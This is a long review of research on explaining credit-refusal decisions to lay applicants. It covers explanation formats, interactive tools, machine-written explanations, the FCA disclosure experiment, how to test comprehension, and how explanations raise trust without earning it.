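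In two of the questions, participants had to say what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. The right answer was that the chart did not show this, but 91% of them predicted a rise or a fall. The researchers suspect that many relied on common sense, for instance by assuming that more crime must lower house prices.

An applicant could make the same mistake with the loan chart by subtracting the 4 points for the card balance from 18%. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes adding information that addresses a likely misreading, rather than listing everything an explanation leaves out, which would overwhelm people. Under the loan chart, the lender could write: "These bars do not show what would happen if you changed one thing. With a lower card balance, our estimate would be 10%."

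Readers may not notice that they need such a note. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave non-technical users a table of SHAP values, first in sessions with 40 people and then online with 107. Participants became less convinced that they understood the model after the researchers tested them on it.

### Text or chart

The earlier cancer example of occlusion comes from an experiment by Rago and colleagues with 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP values in a chart. Half also saw occlusion values in a chart, and the other half saw them as a bulleted list of sentences, such as "heavy smoking increased this risk by 17.675%". Each person read about four fictional patients and rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10.

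| Average perceived understanding | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

The public's average rating was about one point higher when the occlusion explanation was presented as text rather than as a chart with the same numbers (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.9), so the true effect could be anywhere from trivial to large. When both methods were shown as charts, the public's ratings did not detectably differ between SHAP and the simpler occlusion method. The students felt they understood occlusion equally well as text or as a chart.

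To measure comprehension, the researchers asked people to choose the meaning of the percentages from four definitions. The results imply that a typical member of the public would choose correctly about 32% of the time for SHAP and 24% for occlusion, compared with 25% by guessing. Neither result was reliably better than chance. Yet 72% of the public correctly named the most important feature for at least three of the four patients, so people can evidently find the largest percentage without knowing what it measures.

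The definitions test may have been too hard. Its correct answer for SHAP was "a representative importance of this feature's value relative to the baseline value", followed by a clause about "different configurations" of the other features. The researchers also combined the chart and text results for this test, so they can't tell whether text helped people understand the numbers or only made them feel that they did.

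Two parallel online experiments, each with 140 people, varied the type of explanation and its format separately. One used a model that predicts obesity, and the other used a model that predicts reoffending. Participants saw a feature attribution, a rule (a few conditions that nearly always lead to the same prediction) or a counterfactual, shown as a chart or bulleted text. A control group saw no explanation. Everyone then picked the features they thought the model had used.

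The type of explanation had a clear effect on the share of a person's picks that matched the features in the explanation. In the obesity experiment, the median share was about 90% for rules, over 50% for attributions and 30% for counterfactuals, which was roughly the same as with no explanation. Format, meaning text or chart, had no detectable effect on this share, but in the obesity experiment people became more confident in their own predictions after seeing charts than after reading text.

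These results are a little unfair to counterfactuals. "With a lower card balance, we would have approved the loan" mentions only one feature, so a reader who also picked missed payments would lose marks, even if the model does use them. The experiments had only 20 people for each combination of explanation and format, so they could also have missed moderate effects. In the obesity experiment, people identified more features from text when the explanation was an attribution or a rule, but more from charts when it was a counterfactual. The reoffending experiment found no clear effect of this kind.

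People may also prefer a format they read less accurately. Rago and colleagues cite an earlier study by Szymanski and others in which lay users preferred visual explanations but misread them more often than text. In the experiment on loan advice described earlier, by contrast, readers did equally well with tables, sentences and number lines. They saw a few values for each feature, which are easy to follow in any layout.

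### Text and charts together

In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues tested a combination of text and visual explanations on 262 people who had recently lived with chronic pain. Participants told an app about a painful episode, and it recommended exercises or information and explained why. At first, 143 got text explanations and 119 got visual ones. Everyone then described another episode and got both formats.

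Most participants preferred text and visuals combined. Of those who started with text, 73.7% chose the combination over text alone, and of those who started with the visual version, 83.7% chose the combination over visuals alone. Participants found the visual version quick to scan, but some saw it as a summary of what they had told the app rather than an explanation. They found text more informative but less engaging.

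However, the two formats differed in content. The visual version showed which themes in the person's answers had led to the recommendation. The text also explained why those themes mattered, for example that negative emotions make pain feel worse. People may have wanted that explanation, whatever its format. They also always saw the combination second, after they had learned how the app worked.

Combining the two formats did not detectably change ratings of trust, transparency, persuasiveness or satisfaction. The researchers report that people found the combination more useful, but the average changes they give are small and differ in direction. On a 100-point scale, usefulness ratings rose by 1.6 points among people who enjoy hard thinking less than most and fell by 3.9 points among those who enjoy it more. Szymanski and colleagues did not test comprehension, so their experiment supports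 offering both formats to people who want them but can't show that the combination is clearer.

### Letting readers try other values

An interactive explanation lets readers change the data and see how the result changes. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 199 American adults recruited online, about 70% of whom had little or no knowledge of algorithms. The model in the study used 15 attributes to sort applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

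The control group saw only a list of the attributes. Two groups could browse 20 fixed examples, and two could change an applicant's details and watch the decision update. In each pair, one group also saw a bar that broke the score down by attribute. Participants then answered 12 questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. To stop people from relying on common sense, the researchers hid the names of some attributes and asked what raising them would do.

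| Explanation | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed examples | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed examples and breakdown | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable details | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable details and breakdown | 7.5 | 11.9 |

People who could interact with the explanation answered about two more questions correctly and took nearly five minutes longer. Those shown the breakdown answered about one more question correctly but did not feel that they understood more. None of the explanations detectably changed trust in the algorithm, and some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making the decision no matter how well they understood it. Even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong, although participants earned a bonus for correct answers, which gave them a reason to keep experimenting.

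Bove and colleagues found no such benefit from exploration in the car insurance study described earlier. One likely reason is that the two studies asked different types of question. Cheng and colleagues mostly asked people to predict what the algorithm would do with particular applicants, which is what people practise when they change values and watch the result. The car insurance participants instead judged statements about the model, and even those without the interactive tools had detailed cards.

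Interaction therefore suits an applicant who wants to know what would happen with a lower card balance. The tool should open with the applicant's own record and show the 15% limit next to the estimate. When the applicant lowers the balance, the tool immediately shows the new estimate of 10%, which a chart can't provide. But applicants have to think of the right change to try, and *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* warns that access to more information does not guarantee understanding. The lender should therefore suggest one or two changes to try first.

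A conversation can also help people who don't know what to try. Rago and colleagues cite an experiment by Schmude and others in which people understood dialogue and interactive explanations better than text, and liked them more. A lender could offer such a conversation by phone, with a staff member who can see the applicant's record and rerun the model. A chatbot could do the same at any hour, provided it takes every estimate from the scoring model.

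### Explanations written by language models

A lender can also have a language model write the explanation. The safe method is to calculate the reasons first and use the language model only to put them into words. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a software tool for comparing explanation methods, works this way because a language model that explains a decision on its own may give reasons that had nothing to do with it. For example, it might say that the invented lender refused the applicant because of a low income, even though the scoring model never uses income.

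*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added machine-written text to seven kinds of explanation graphic, including SHAP and LIME charts. Perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 on five-point scales. People with less experience of such graphics gained more. Lay readers also gained more in the small study by Dwiyanti and colleagues.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises work by Martens and colleagues, who turned SHAP values and counterfactuals into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the original explanations in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactuals. Their measured understanding of the model's reasoning also tended to be much better with stories than with raw SHAP values. But raw SHAP values are a weak comparison, and a sentence written by a person might have done as well.

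The text also has to match the calculation. The same paper describes Explingo, a system by Zytek and colleagues in which one language model writes the explanation and another grades it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The explanations did particularly well on accuracy and completeness, though they were sometimes too long.

Good average grades can still leave many faulty letters. Suppose each statement in a machine-written letter has a 99% chance of matching the calculation, and each letter contains five statements. If the errors are independent, the share of letters with at least one error is:

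1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

A lender that sends 10,000 such letters would therefore misinform about 490 applicants.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) lists the usual ways to evaluate these texts: automatic measures, user surveys and grading by another language model. A survey can show whether a letter is readable, but applicants who have never seen the calculation can't tell whether the letter matches it. A second language model can compare the two, but it may miss the same errors as the first. An ordinary program can check more reliably that every feature, number and direction in the letter matches the calculated table. Plausible additions are harder to catch, such as the mention of alcohol in the liver disease example from Dwiyanti and colleagues.

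For most refusal letters, a lender can avoid these risks by using fixed sentences with gaps for the numbers, such as "Your card balance of €[amount] raised our estimate by [number] points." Staff can use a language model to draft and translate the sentences, then check each one once. Some participants in Dwiyanti and colleagues' study particularly valued an explanation in their own language, and checked translations would provide one without risking a new error in every letter.

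### Why the experiments disagree

In several of these studies, format and content varied together, so their effects can't be separated. Rago and colleagues had no text version of SHAP because they could not find a description that was both faithful and easy to follow. The text in the chronic pain app gave reasons that the visual version lacked. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would have to use the same values, comparison and caption in each version, as in the two loan charts above.

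The studies also define understanding differently. Some test whether readers can name the biggest reason for a score, which only requires finding the longest bar or largest number. Others test whether readers can predict a new result, which requires some idea of how the model works, or define a SHAP value, which requires knowledge of the method that few applicants need. A format can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. The most useful tests for a refused applicant are whether they can spot a wrong entry and say how a lower card balance would affect the result.

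Most participants also judged cases that did not affect them, such as houses, fictional patients and other people's university applications. Someone who has just been refused a loan may read more carefully, or may be too upset or hurried to study a chart. Participants in the chronic pain study described their own pain, but that study tested preferences rather than comprehension.

### Formats for different readers and media

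Designers should not rely on guesses about what readers want. Girmay and Möhrle asked 13 people from dairy software companies which explanation would suit farmers best. Six chose simple rules, and some of those who chose text argued that farmers have little time and want brief information. But many of the farmers preferred a chart of how a cow's measurements had changed over time, and one found the text not detailed enough. No format was a clear favorite, and several farmers wanted to switch between them.

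The evidence is too thin to name one best format, but it supports these defaults for explaining the reasons for a refusal:

| Reader or medium | Format | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Printed letter, up to about four reasons | Sentences with numbers | The public felt they understood text better than charts |
| Many reasons to compare | Bar chart with a caption and a number on every bar | Waterfall charts brought no clear benefit, and force plots did worse |
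| Applicant planning to reapply | Direct advice, plus an interactive tool online | Readers wrongly infer the effect of changes from charts |
| Applicant with an unusual question | Phone call or supervised chat | A fixed text can't cover every case |
| Screen reader | Sentences, or a properly marked-up list or table | The software can't read numbers from a picture |

A printed letter should make sense on its own, because some applicants have no internet access and others won't follow a link. It can include a phone number and the address of an interactive tool for those who want more. If it includes a chart, the bars should still be distinguishable when printed in black and white.

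For people who use a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud or sends it to a braille display), the lender should write the text version first and then add the chart. The chart's description should give the reasons and their effects, for example "An earlier missed payment added 5 points and a high card balance added 4, taking the estimate from 9% to 18%," because a label such as "bar chart of reasons" leaves these out. In an interactive tool, screen reader users need to be able to type a new balance instead of dragging a slider. The page also has to make the software read out the new estimate, because a number that changes silently on the screen is easy to miss.

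## Deciding how much to disclose and testing what readers understood

Once a lender has chosen a format, it has to decide how much to disclose. The letter to the refused applicant could list only the data on file, or it could add the reasons for the refusal, their importance and the exact rule behind it. In a large British experiment, people who got more detail about how a model worked were worse at noticing some of its mistakes. Full disclosure may therefore not be the safer choice, even though it protects the lender from accusations of hiding something.

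### Four explanations of a credit card decision

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, published the experiment in February 2025 as a research note, *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 8,860 UK adults online and randomly divided them into four groups. Each person imagined applying for a credit card. They read a profile of the applicant, which they had to treat as true, and then a letter with the lender's decision and an explanation. The researchers warned them that the lender's algorithm could make errors. Participants could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know, and they earned money for every right answer.

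Everyone judged the same five decisions, but each group got a different explanation:

- The data explanation listed all six items the algorithm could use, such as income and late payments, with the average for past applicants and the source of each item. It did not show which items had mattered.
- The features explanation listed only the items the algorithm had used for this applicant, how important each was and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval.
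- The combined explanation added averages and sources to the features explanation.
- The last group got the combined explanation plus the decision rule, for example that the lender rejects anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts opened in the past 24 months. In practice, that means one or more.

To create the decisions, the researchers built a simple model from real credit files that predicts whether someone will miss a payment within 12 months. Two of the decisions were correct, one an acceptance and the other a refusal. The other three were wrongful refusals:

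| Error | What the participant could see |
|---|---|
| Wrong data | The letter listed a debt collection account, but the profile showed none |
| Too much weight on one feature | The algorithm looked only at one debt collection account and ignored an income of £180,000 and low card use |
| A relevant feature ignored | The algorithm counted a late payment and high card use but ignored an income of £280,000 |

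Of the three errors, participants could directly check only the wrong data, by comparing the letter with the profile. For the other two, they had to judge whether the algorithm's logic made sense.

The table shows the share of right judgements with the data explanation, and how many percentage points higher or lower the other groups were.

| Result | Data | Features | Combined | Combined plus rule |
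|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| A relevant feature ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

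The people who got the least detail about the model made the best judgments overall, yet they were the least likely to feel they had enough information. Confidence rose with more detail, but the researchers had asked how confident people would feel about disagreeing with a decision "if you thought it was wrong". Detail can reasonably make people more willing to object, but that doesn't help someone who doesn't notice the mistake.

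The overall score also depends on the mix of errors. Two of the three wrongful refusals came from bad logic, where detail did harm. The wrong-data row, where detail slightly helped two of the three groups, is more relevant to a lender whose mistakes are mostly wrong entries.

The benefit looks larger when participants also had to identify the error. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), 69% of the people in the data group who challenged the wrong-data refusal gave wrong data as their reason, compared with 78% to 80% in the other groups. Nearly two-thirds of the data group therefore challenged the refusal for the right reason, against about three-quarters of the features group. The pattern reverses for the ignored feature, where about 31% of the data group challenged the refusal for the right reason and around half as many did in the other groups. The reason matters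 because, according to the letters, the lender would reconsider only if applicants gave a valid one.

### Why more detail might hurt

Belton and colleagues suggest two hypotheses. One is that people find errors more easily when they have less to read. In the wrong-data case, the features explanation had one row and the data explanation had six, so the false debt was easier to see in the features explanation. This could explain the small benefit of detail for wrong data, but it does not explain why detail did so much harm elsewhere. The benefit might disappear with a model that uses dozens of features, because the features explanation would also be long.

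The other hypothesis is that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether the logic is sensible. The best evidence comes from comparing the two combined explanations, which are the same except that only one includes the rule. With the rule added, the share of people who spotted too much weight on one feature fell from 71% to 59%, and the share who spotted the ignored feature fell from 36% to 31%. Even the share who spotted wrong data fell, from 95% to 93%.

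The gap between the data group and the rest could have another cause. In the case where the algorithm gave one feature too much weight, the data explanation showed the applicant's £180,000 income next to an average of £43,166. The other explanations left income out because the algorithm had not used it. Everyone had seen the income in the profile, but only the data group saw how unusual it was. Some of the harm may have come from leaving out facts in the applicant's favour rather than from adding the algorithm's logic. Belton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the experiment to find the cause.

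The experiment has other limits. Every group received an explanation, because the researchers thought it would be uninformative to ask people to judge decisions they knew nothing about. The experiment therefore compared the four explanations with each other, but not with giving no explanation. The model was much simpler than many real ones, and the researchers used its predictions to define which decisions were wrong. One refused applicant earned £280,000 but had a recent late payment and used 80% of their credit limit. That person is not obviously a good risk, so some people who accepted the refusal may have had sensible reasons. The applicants were also invented. Real applicants know their own finances better, but lenders rarely warn them to expect mistakes, let alone that three in five decisions may be wrong.

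Applicants still need to know the limit and the logic behind a refusal, so these results don't justify keeping the rule secret. They are, however, a reason to consider the order in which a letter presents information. The lender could begin with the data on file, including facts in the applicant's favour and facts the model did not use, and ask whether anything is wrong or missing. It could then give the reasons and the limit, and invite the applicant to question the rule itself: "Our model does not consider your income. If you think that makes this decision unfair, please tell us." Nobody in the FCA experiment saw a sentence like this, so a lender would have to test whether it helps.

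### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Readers can also understand everything in an explanation and still draw conclusions it does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. They read about models that predict whether a patient has a high or low risk of a chronic disease. Each participant saw four types of explanation, each about a different patient and disease.

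For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One concerned information in the explanation, and the other sounded relevant but could not be judged from it. For example, a chart of how much a model relies on each measurement overall shows which measurement is most important to the model, but not whether a higher insulin level would raise or lower the predicted risk.

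| Explanation | Right about what it contains | Right that it doesn't contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of how the result changes with two measurements | 85% | About 24% |
| Chart of each measurement's overall importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The whole model, as an equation or decision tree | 50% | About 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates from the study's regression results. Guessing among three possible answers would be right a third of the time, so people did worse than guessing on three of the four explanations.

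Participants found the two charts the easiest explanations, but they also drew unsupported conclusions from them most often. People who understood what an explanation contained were not detectably better at recognising what it left out. With the importance chart and the whole model, those who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who realised they couldn't tell.

The comparison between explanations is less secure, because each was tested with different statements and some may have been harder than others. People may also be reluctant to choose "cannot infer" in a quiz, since quiz questions usually have an answer. But refused applicants have a similar motive to find an answer, because they want to know what to do. If the lender tells them only that a lower card balance would have led to approval, many will probably conclude that the balance was the main reason for the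 refusal. In the counterfactual part of the study, 61% of participants didn't recognise that they couldn't draw that kind of conclusion.

Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone can list everything an explanation leaves out. They suggest adding a second explanation with the information readers would otherwise be likely to make up. In the loan example, the lender could follow its advice about the balance with a sentence on how much each of the two reasons contributed.

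### Feeling informed and being informed

Asking applicants whether the letter was clear would miss most of these problems. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), 35 human resources employees and 35 job-seekers used a dashboard for checking whether an algorithm is fair. How well they felt they understood the dashboard was only weakly related to their test scores. The employees judged their own understanding no more accurately than the job-seekers did. Only the time spent on the task predicted whether someone correctly identified a biased group.

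People can also give high ratings to an explanation that tells them little they didn't already know. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compares useful explanations with "placebic" ones, which mostly repeat facts that participants already know. It concludes that researchers should not rely on people's ratings unless they also have objective measures. The participants, much like most refused applicants, had no expertise in machine learning or the subject of the task.

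Ngai and colleagues found the opposite in their study of a diabetes risk display, where people often understood more than they thought. The display compared a patient's risk with the population average, showed what had raised or lowered it, and let people change the patient's age, weight and smoking status. Participants rated their understanding of eight topics from 1 to 5 and then answered questions about each, such as what the risk percentage meant in their own words. The researchers graded the answers and compared them with the ratings. Six of the nine people in this comparison understood the main display better than they had thought, and eight had underestimated their understanding of the effects of changing the patient's details.

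This is weak evidence that people underestimate themselves. The comparison covers only nine of the 15 participants, most participants had a scientific or technical background, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The result also depends on how generously the researchers graded, because a confidence rating of 3 need not correspond to an answer graded 3. Some questions were easy, such as whether the patient's risk was above or below the average shown beside it. But one participant did not know that "T2D" meant type 2 diabetes, and another could not tell whether the percentage covered ten years or a lifetime.

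Still, a display full of unfamiliar terms plausibly makes people feel more lost than they are. In the experiment on loan advice described earlier, people's ratings of their own understanding rose along with their test results. The gap between rated and actual understanding varies in size and perhaps in direction, so a lender can't correct its survey results by subtracting a fixed amount. It has to ask questions that have right answers.

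### Deciding what to test

Some regulators already expect companies to test what they tell consumers. Belton and colleagues note that the FCA's Consumer Duty requires British financial firms, where appropriate, to test and monitor the effect of their communications. The US Food and Drug Administration sometimes requires companies to test whether consumers understand a proposed label for a non-prescription medicine, as its *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) explains. A lender can test a refusal letter in much the same way.

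The lender should start by listing what an applicant must be able to do after reading the letter. For the invented loan, the applicant should be able to say what "18 in 100" means, tell how far the estimate is above the limit, spot a wrong entry, work out what a lower card balance would change, and ask for a review with a reason the lender can use. This list also helps the lender decide how much to disclose. If a paragraph helps with none of these tasks and no law requires it in the letter, the lender can move it to a web page or provide it on request.

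The next step is to write questions that test whether people can do these things. Asking them to predict a result is often better than asking them to describe the model. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (2026) takes this approach with social media feeds, because people who can predict what an algorithm will do can better stand up for themselves. Its participants first answered practice questions and learned whether they were right. A lender should leave out the practice, since real applicants get only the letter.

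The FCA experiment shows that one mistake in testing understanding is to ask a question people can answer from common sense. In the data group, 86% correctly said whether a feature raised or lowered the chance of approval, although their explanation didn't cover the direction of any feature's effect. The note and the annex disagree on whether the question was about debts or income.

The other mistake is to offer answer choices that overlap. When the algorithm had put too much weight on one debt, no more than 19% of those who challenged it in any group chose that as the error. Most said it had ignored important information, which is nearly the same complaint.

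### Five questions for the loan letter

Suppose the letter gives the estimate of 18 in 100, the limit of 15 in 100, and the two reasons without their sizes. It also promises to approve a new application within six months if the card balance is €3,000 or less and nothing else has got worse. The lender could ask:

| Question | Right answer | A wrong answer to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| What does "18 in 100" mean in this letter? | Of 100 borrowers with a similar record, about 18 would miss a payment within a year | The applicant will miss 18% of the payments |
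| Would the lender have accepted an estimate of 14 in 100? | Yes | The letter doesn't say |
| The applicant pays the card down to €2,900 and reapplies next month. Nothing else has changed. What will the lender decide? | It will approve the loan | It will refuse, because the missed payment is still on file |
| "The missed payment counted for more than the card balance." Is this true or false, or does the letter not say? | The letter does not say | True |
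| Another applicant gets the same letter but has never missed a payment. What should they do first? | Tell the lender that the entry is wrong and ask for a review | Pay down the card and reapply |

The second question tests whether people can use the limit, which matters more than remembering it. The fourth is modelled on the statements that Xuan and colleagues used. If many people get it wrong, the lender should consider printing the sizes of the two reasons. Both the question and its right answer would then change.

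The last question includes a wrong score, but one such case is not enough. The lender should also show people complete letters alongside applicants' records and ask whether they would accept or challenge each decision, and why. Some letters should contain a wrong entry, a balance of €2,800 that the lender has treated as high, or a payment that was late only because the bank's system failed. Others should be correct. In the FCA experiment, someone who challenged every decision would have got three out of five right without reading anything. The lender should therefore report separately how many people challenged faulty refusals and how many challenged sound ones.

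### Running the test

A small trial should come first, because the questions themselves can confuse people. Xuan and colleagues tried their questions on 12 researchers and then on 15 members of the public before the main study. A lender could sit with ten people as they read the letter aloud and say what they think it means.

For the main test, the lender should recruit people who struggle with numbers or reading. According to the market research magazine Quirk's, the FDA's guidance calls for enough participants who read at or below an American eighth-grade level (about age 13 or 14). According to the magazine, companies usually run these studies in shopping malls, where interviews reach too many young people and may include few people with low literacy. Online panels can be unrepresentative too. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, 64% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The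 lender could reserve a third of the places for people who score low on a short numeracy test, interview some of them by phone or in person, and report the group's results separately.

The lender should then randomly assign people to receive the full letter, a plain version with only the data and a short reason, or the decision with no explanation. Comparing the full and plain versions shows whether the extra detail helps. The group without an explanation shows how much people can work out from common sense. If 70% of that group answers a question correctly and 72% of those with the full letter do, people learned very little about it from the letter. The lender could add a fourth group that gets a letter as long as the full one but with no real explanation, to check whether length alone makes people feel better informed.

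The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% correct, at the usual standard of significance, each group needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290 people

Three groups would therefore require about 870 people. The FCA used much larger groups, of about 2,215 people each, because the researchers wanted to detect differences of 5 points and allowed for several comparisons.

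The lender should set the pass mark before it sees any results, so that it isn't tempted to settle for whatever the letter achieves. It could require at least 80% correct answers to each question, both overall and among people with low numeracy. An average across questions could hide a serious misunderstanding. If 90% of readers answered four questions correctly but only 40% correctly answered the one about wrong entries, the average would still be 80%. The lender could also require that people who get the full letter challenge at least as many faulty refusals as people who get the plain version.

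These standards are hard to meet. All the letters in the FCA experiment stated that the algorithm did not make decisions on its own, but at most 46% of any group could correctly describe its role afterwards. If a letter fails, the lender should rewrite it and test it on new people, because the first group has already seen the questions.

Finally, the lender needs to test again whenever it changes the model. A new model might consider income, so paying down the card would no longer guarantee approval, or it might use features that need a different explanation. People may also need to know that the rule has changed, as the complaints about SCHUFA's new score showed. If only the numbers in the letter change, a short test of the affected questions should be enough. Between tests, the lender can count how many applicants report wrong entries and how many of those reports are correct. If reports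 fall after a rewrite but regular checks find just as many errors in the files, the new letter is probably making mistakes harder to spot.

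## Measuring whether explanations earn trust or only raise it

Applicants can understand a refusal letter and still accept a refusal they should challenge. Researchers often judge an explanation by whether it raises trust, but they use "trust" to mean three things: what people say about a score, whether people rely on it, and whether people rely on it only when it is right. An explanation can raise stated trust and reliance while making people worse at telling right scores from wrong ones.

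### One hundred scores

Suppose people accept or reject each of 100 scores, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. Without an explanation, they accept 80% of the right scores and 30% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 90% of each.

| Result | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right scores accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong scores accepted, out of 20 | 6 | 18 |
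| All scores accepted | 70 | 90 |
| Correct judgements | 78 | 74 |
| Share of accepted scores that are wrong | 9% | 20% |

With this explanation, people make four more mistakes and accept wrong scores at the same rate as right ones, so their acceptance is no longer evidence that a score is right. A lender that judged the explanation by counting acceptances would still call it a success.

The number of correct judgements can also be misleading. Someone who accepted all 100 scores without reading them would get 80 right, more than either group. If 95 of the scores were right and five wrong, the same explanation would raise the number of correct judgements from 79.5 to 86, even though people who saw it still couldn't tell right scores from wrong ones. It is therefore better to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong scores separately. In this example, the explanation reduces the gap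 between those rates from 50 percentage points to zero.

Refused applicants who accept their score usually don't challenge the decision. If the refusal was wrong, they lose the loan, whereas challenging a correct refusal would have taken only a little time. The rise from six to 18 accepted mistakes therefore matters more to applicants than the totals do.

People who agree with a wrong score may not have been persuaded by it. Yao (2026) points out in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, a master's thesis from Leiden University, that people may have held the same view before they saw the advice. Researchers therefore have to record people's judgement before showing them the score and then check whether it changes.

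### What people say about trust

Most studies measure stated trust with a questionnaire. The Trust in Automation questionnaire, for example, asks people to rate 19 statements from 1 to 5. The statements cover the system's reliability, predictability and familiarity, its developers' intentions, the person's general tendency to trust, and trust in the system itself. Other questionnaires cover different things. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on which aspects of an explanation to measure or how to define them.

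A high total trust score can also include things an explanation shouldn't affect. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used the Trust in Automation questionnaire to test explanations of software that chooses which settings to try next. Total trust rose from the baseline with every format. But so did familiarity, which people may gain from using a system for longer, and the general tendency to trust, which people are supposed to have before they use the system.

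The broadest estimate comes from *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024. The correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.2 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.22), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call it "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak by the scale they cite.

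The narrow interval is for the average, and results varied much more from study to study. About 78% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Given the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in another similar study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4, so a lender can't conclude from the average that its own letter will raise trust.

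Sixty of the 90 studies relied mainly on surveys and questionnaires, so the pooled figure mostly measures how much people said they trusted the systems. It doesn't show whether the systems deserved that trust.

Reported effects are much larger in some single experiments. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants made simulated loan decisions with AI help and rated their trust from 1 to 5. Average trust was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with basic ones, 3.87 with contextual ones and 4.22 with interactive ones. Explanations influenced novices most, while experts adjusted their trust to the quality of the system. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues' interactive explanations of university admissions improved understanding without detectably changing trust.

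Explanations can even lower trust in an accurate model. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* reports a 2019 experiment in which explanations reduced stated trust in a model that was right 97% of the time and made no difference to trust in one that was right 3% of the time. This may be because the accurate model relied on statistical patterns that looked odd to people who expected human reasoning.

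Trust may also have little to do with the explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in which Vienna residents used a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the details of the calculation, but they trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had built it, not a company seeking profit. A bank that sent the same explanation might get a different response.

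*Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of AI systems that look up documents before they answer, also found that people's trust in an answer did not always match its objective quality. Some participants ignored the explanations because they felt they already knew the topic.

### Reasons without content

The idea that people will accept any reason at all comes from an experiment at a university copying machine in New York. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) describe how an experimenter asked 120 people for permission to go first. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if they had more.

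| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but no better than giving no reason for big ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a familiar request without thinking about its content, unless agreeing takes some effort.

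The evidence for this is thin. Each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people, so the jump from 60% to 93% represents five people. The statistician Andrew Gelman calculated in *Mindlessness in the Interpretation of a Study on Mindlessness* (2024) that the contrast between small and big favours was also too uncertain to support firm conclusions. The psychologist Valerie Folkes failed to reproduce the result in a partial replication, *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*. People were less willing to help someone who said "I don't want to wait" than someone who said they felt ill, which suggests that they did listen to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one popular accounts repeat.

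In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) used a mock nutrition app to test how empty explanations affect trust. Thirty people with an IT background chose meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad but wanted to lose weight. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

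People given empty explanations and people given real ones reported similar trust, and both groups reported more than people given none. Four people in each of these groups chose the salad, while nobody in the group without explanations did. With groups this small, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 9 times in 100. The "empty" text also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, so people who chose the salad may have been responding to that promise, which is a real reason if they believed it.

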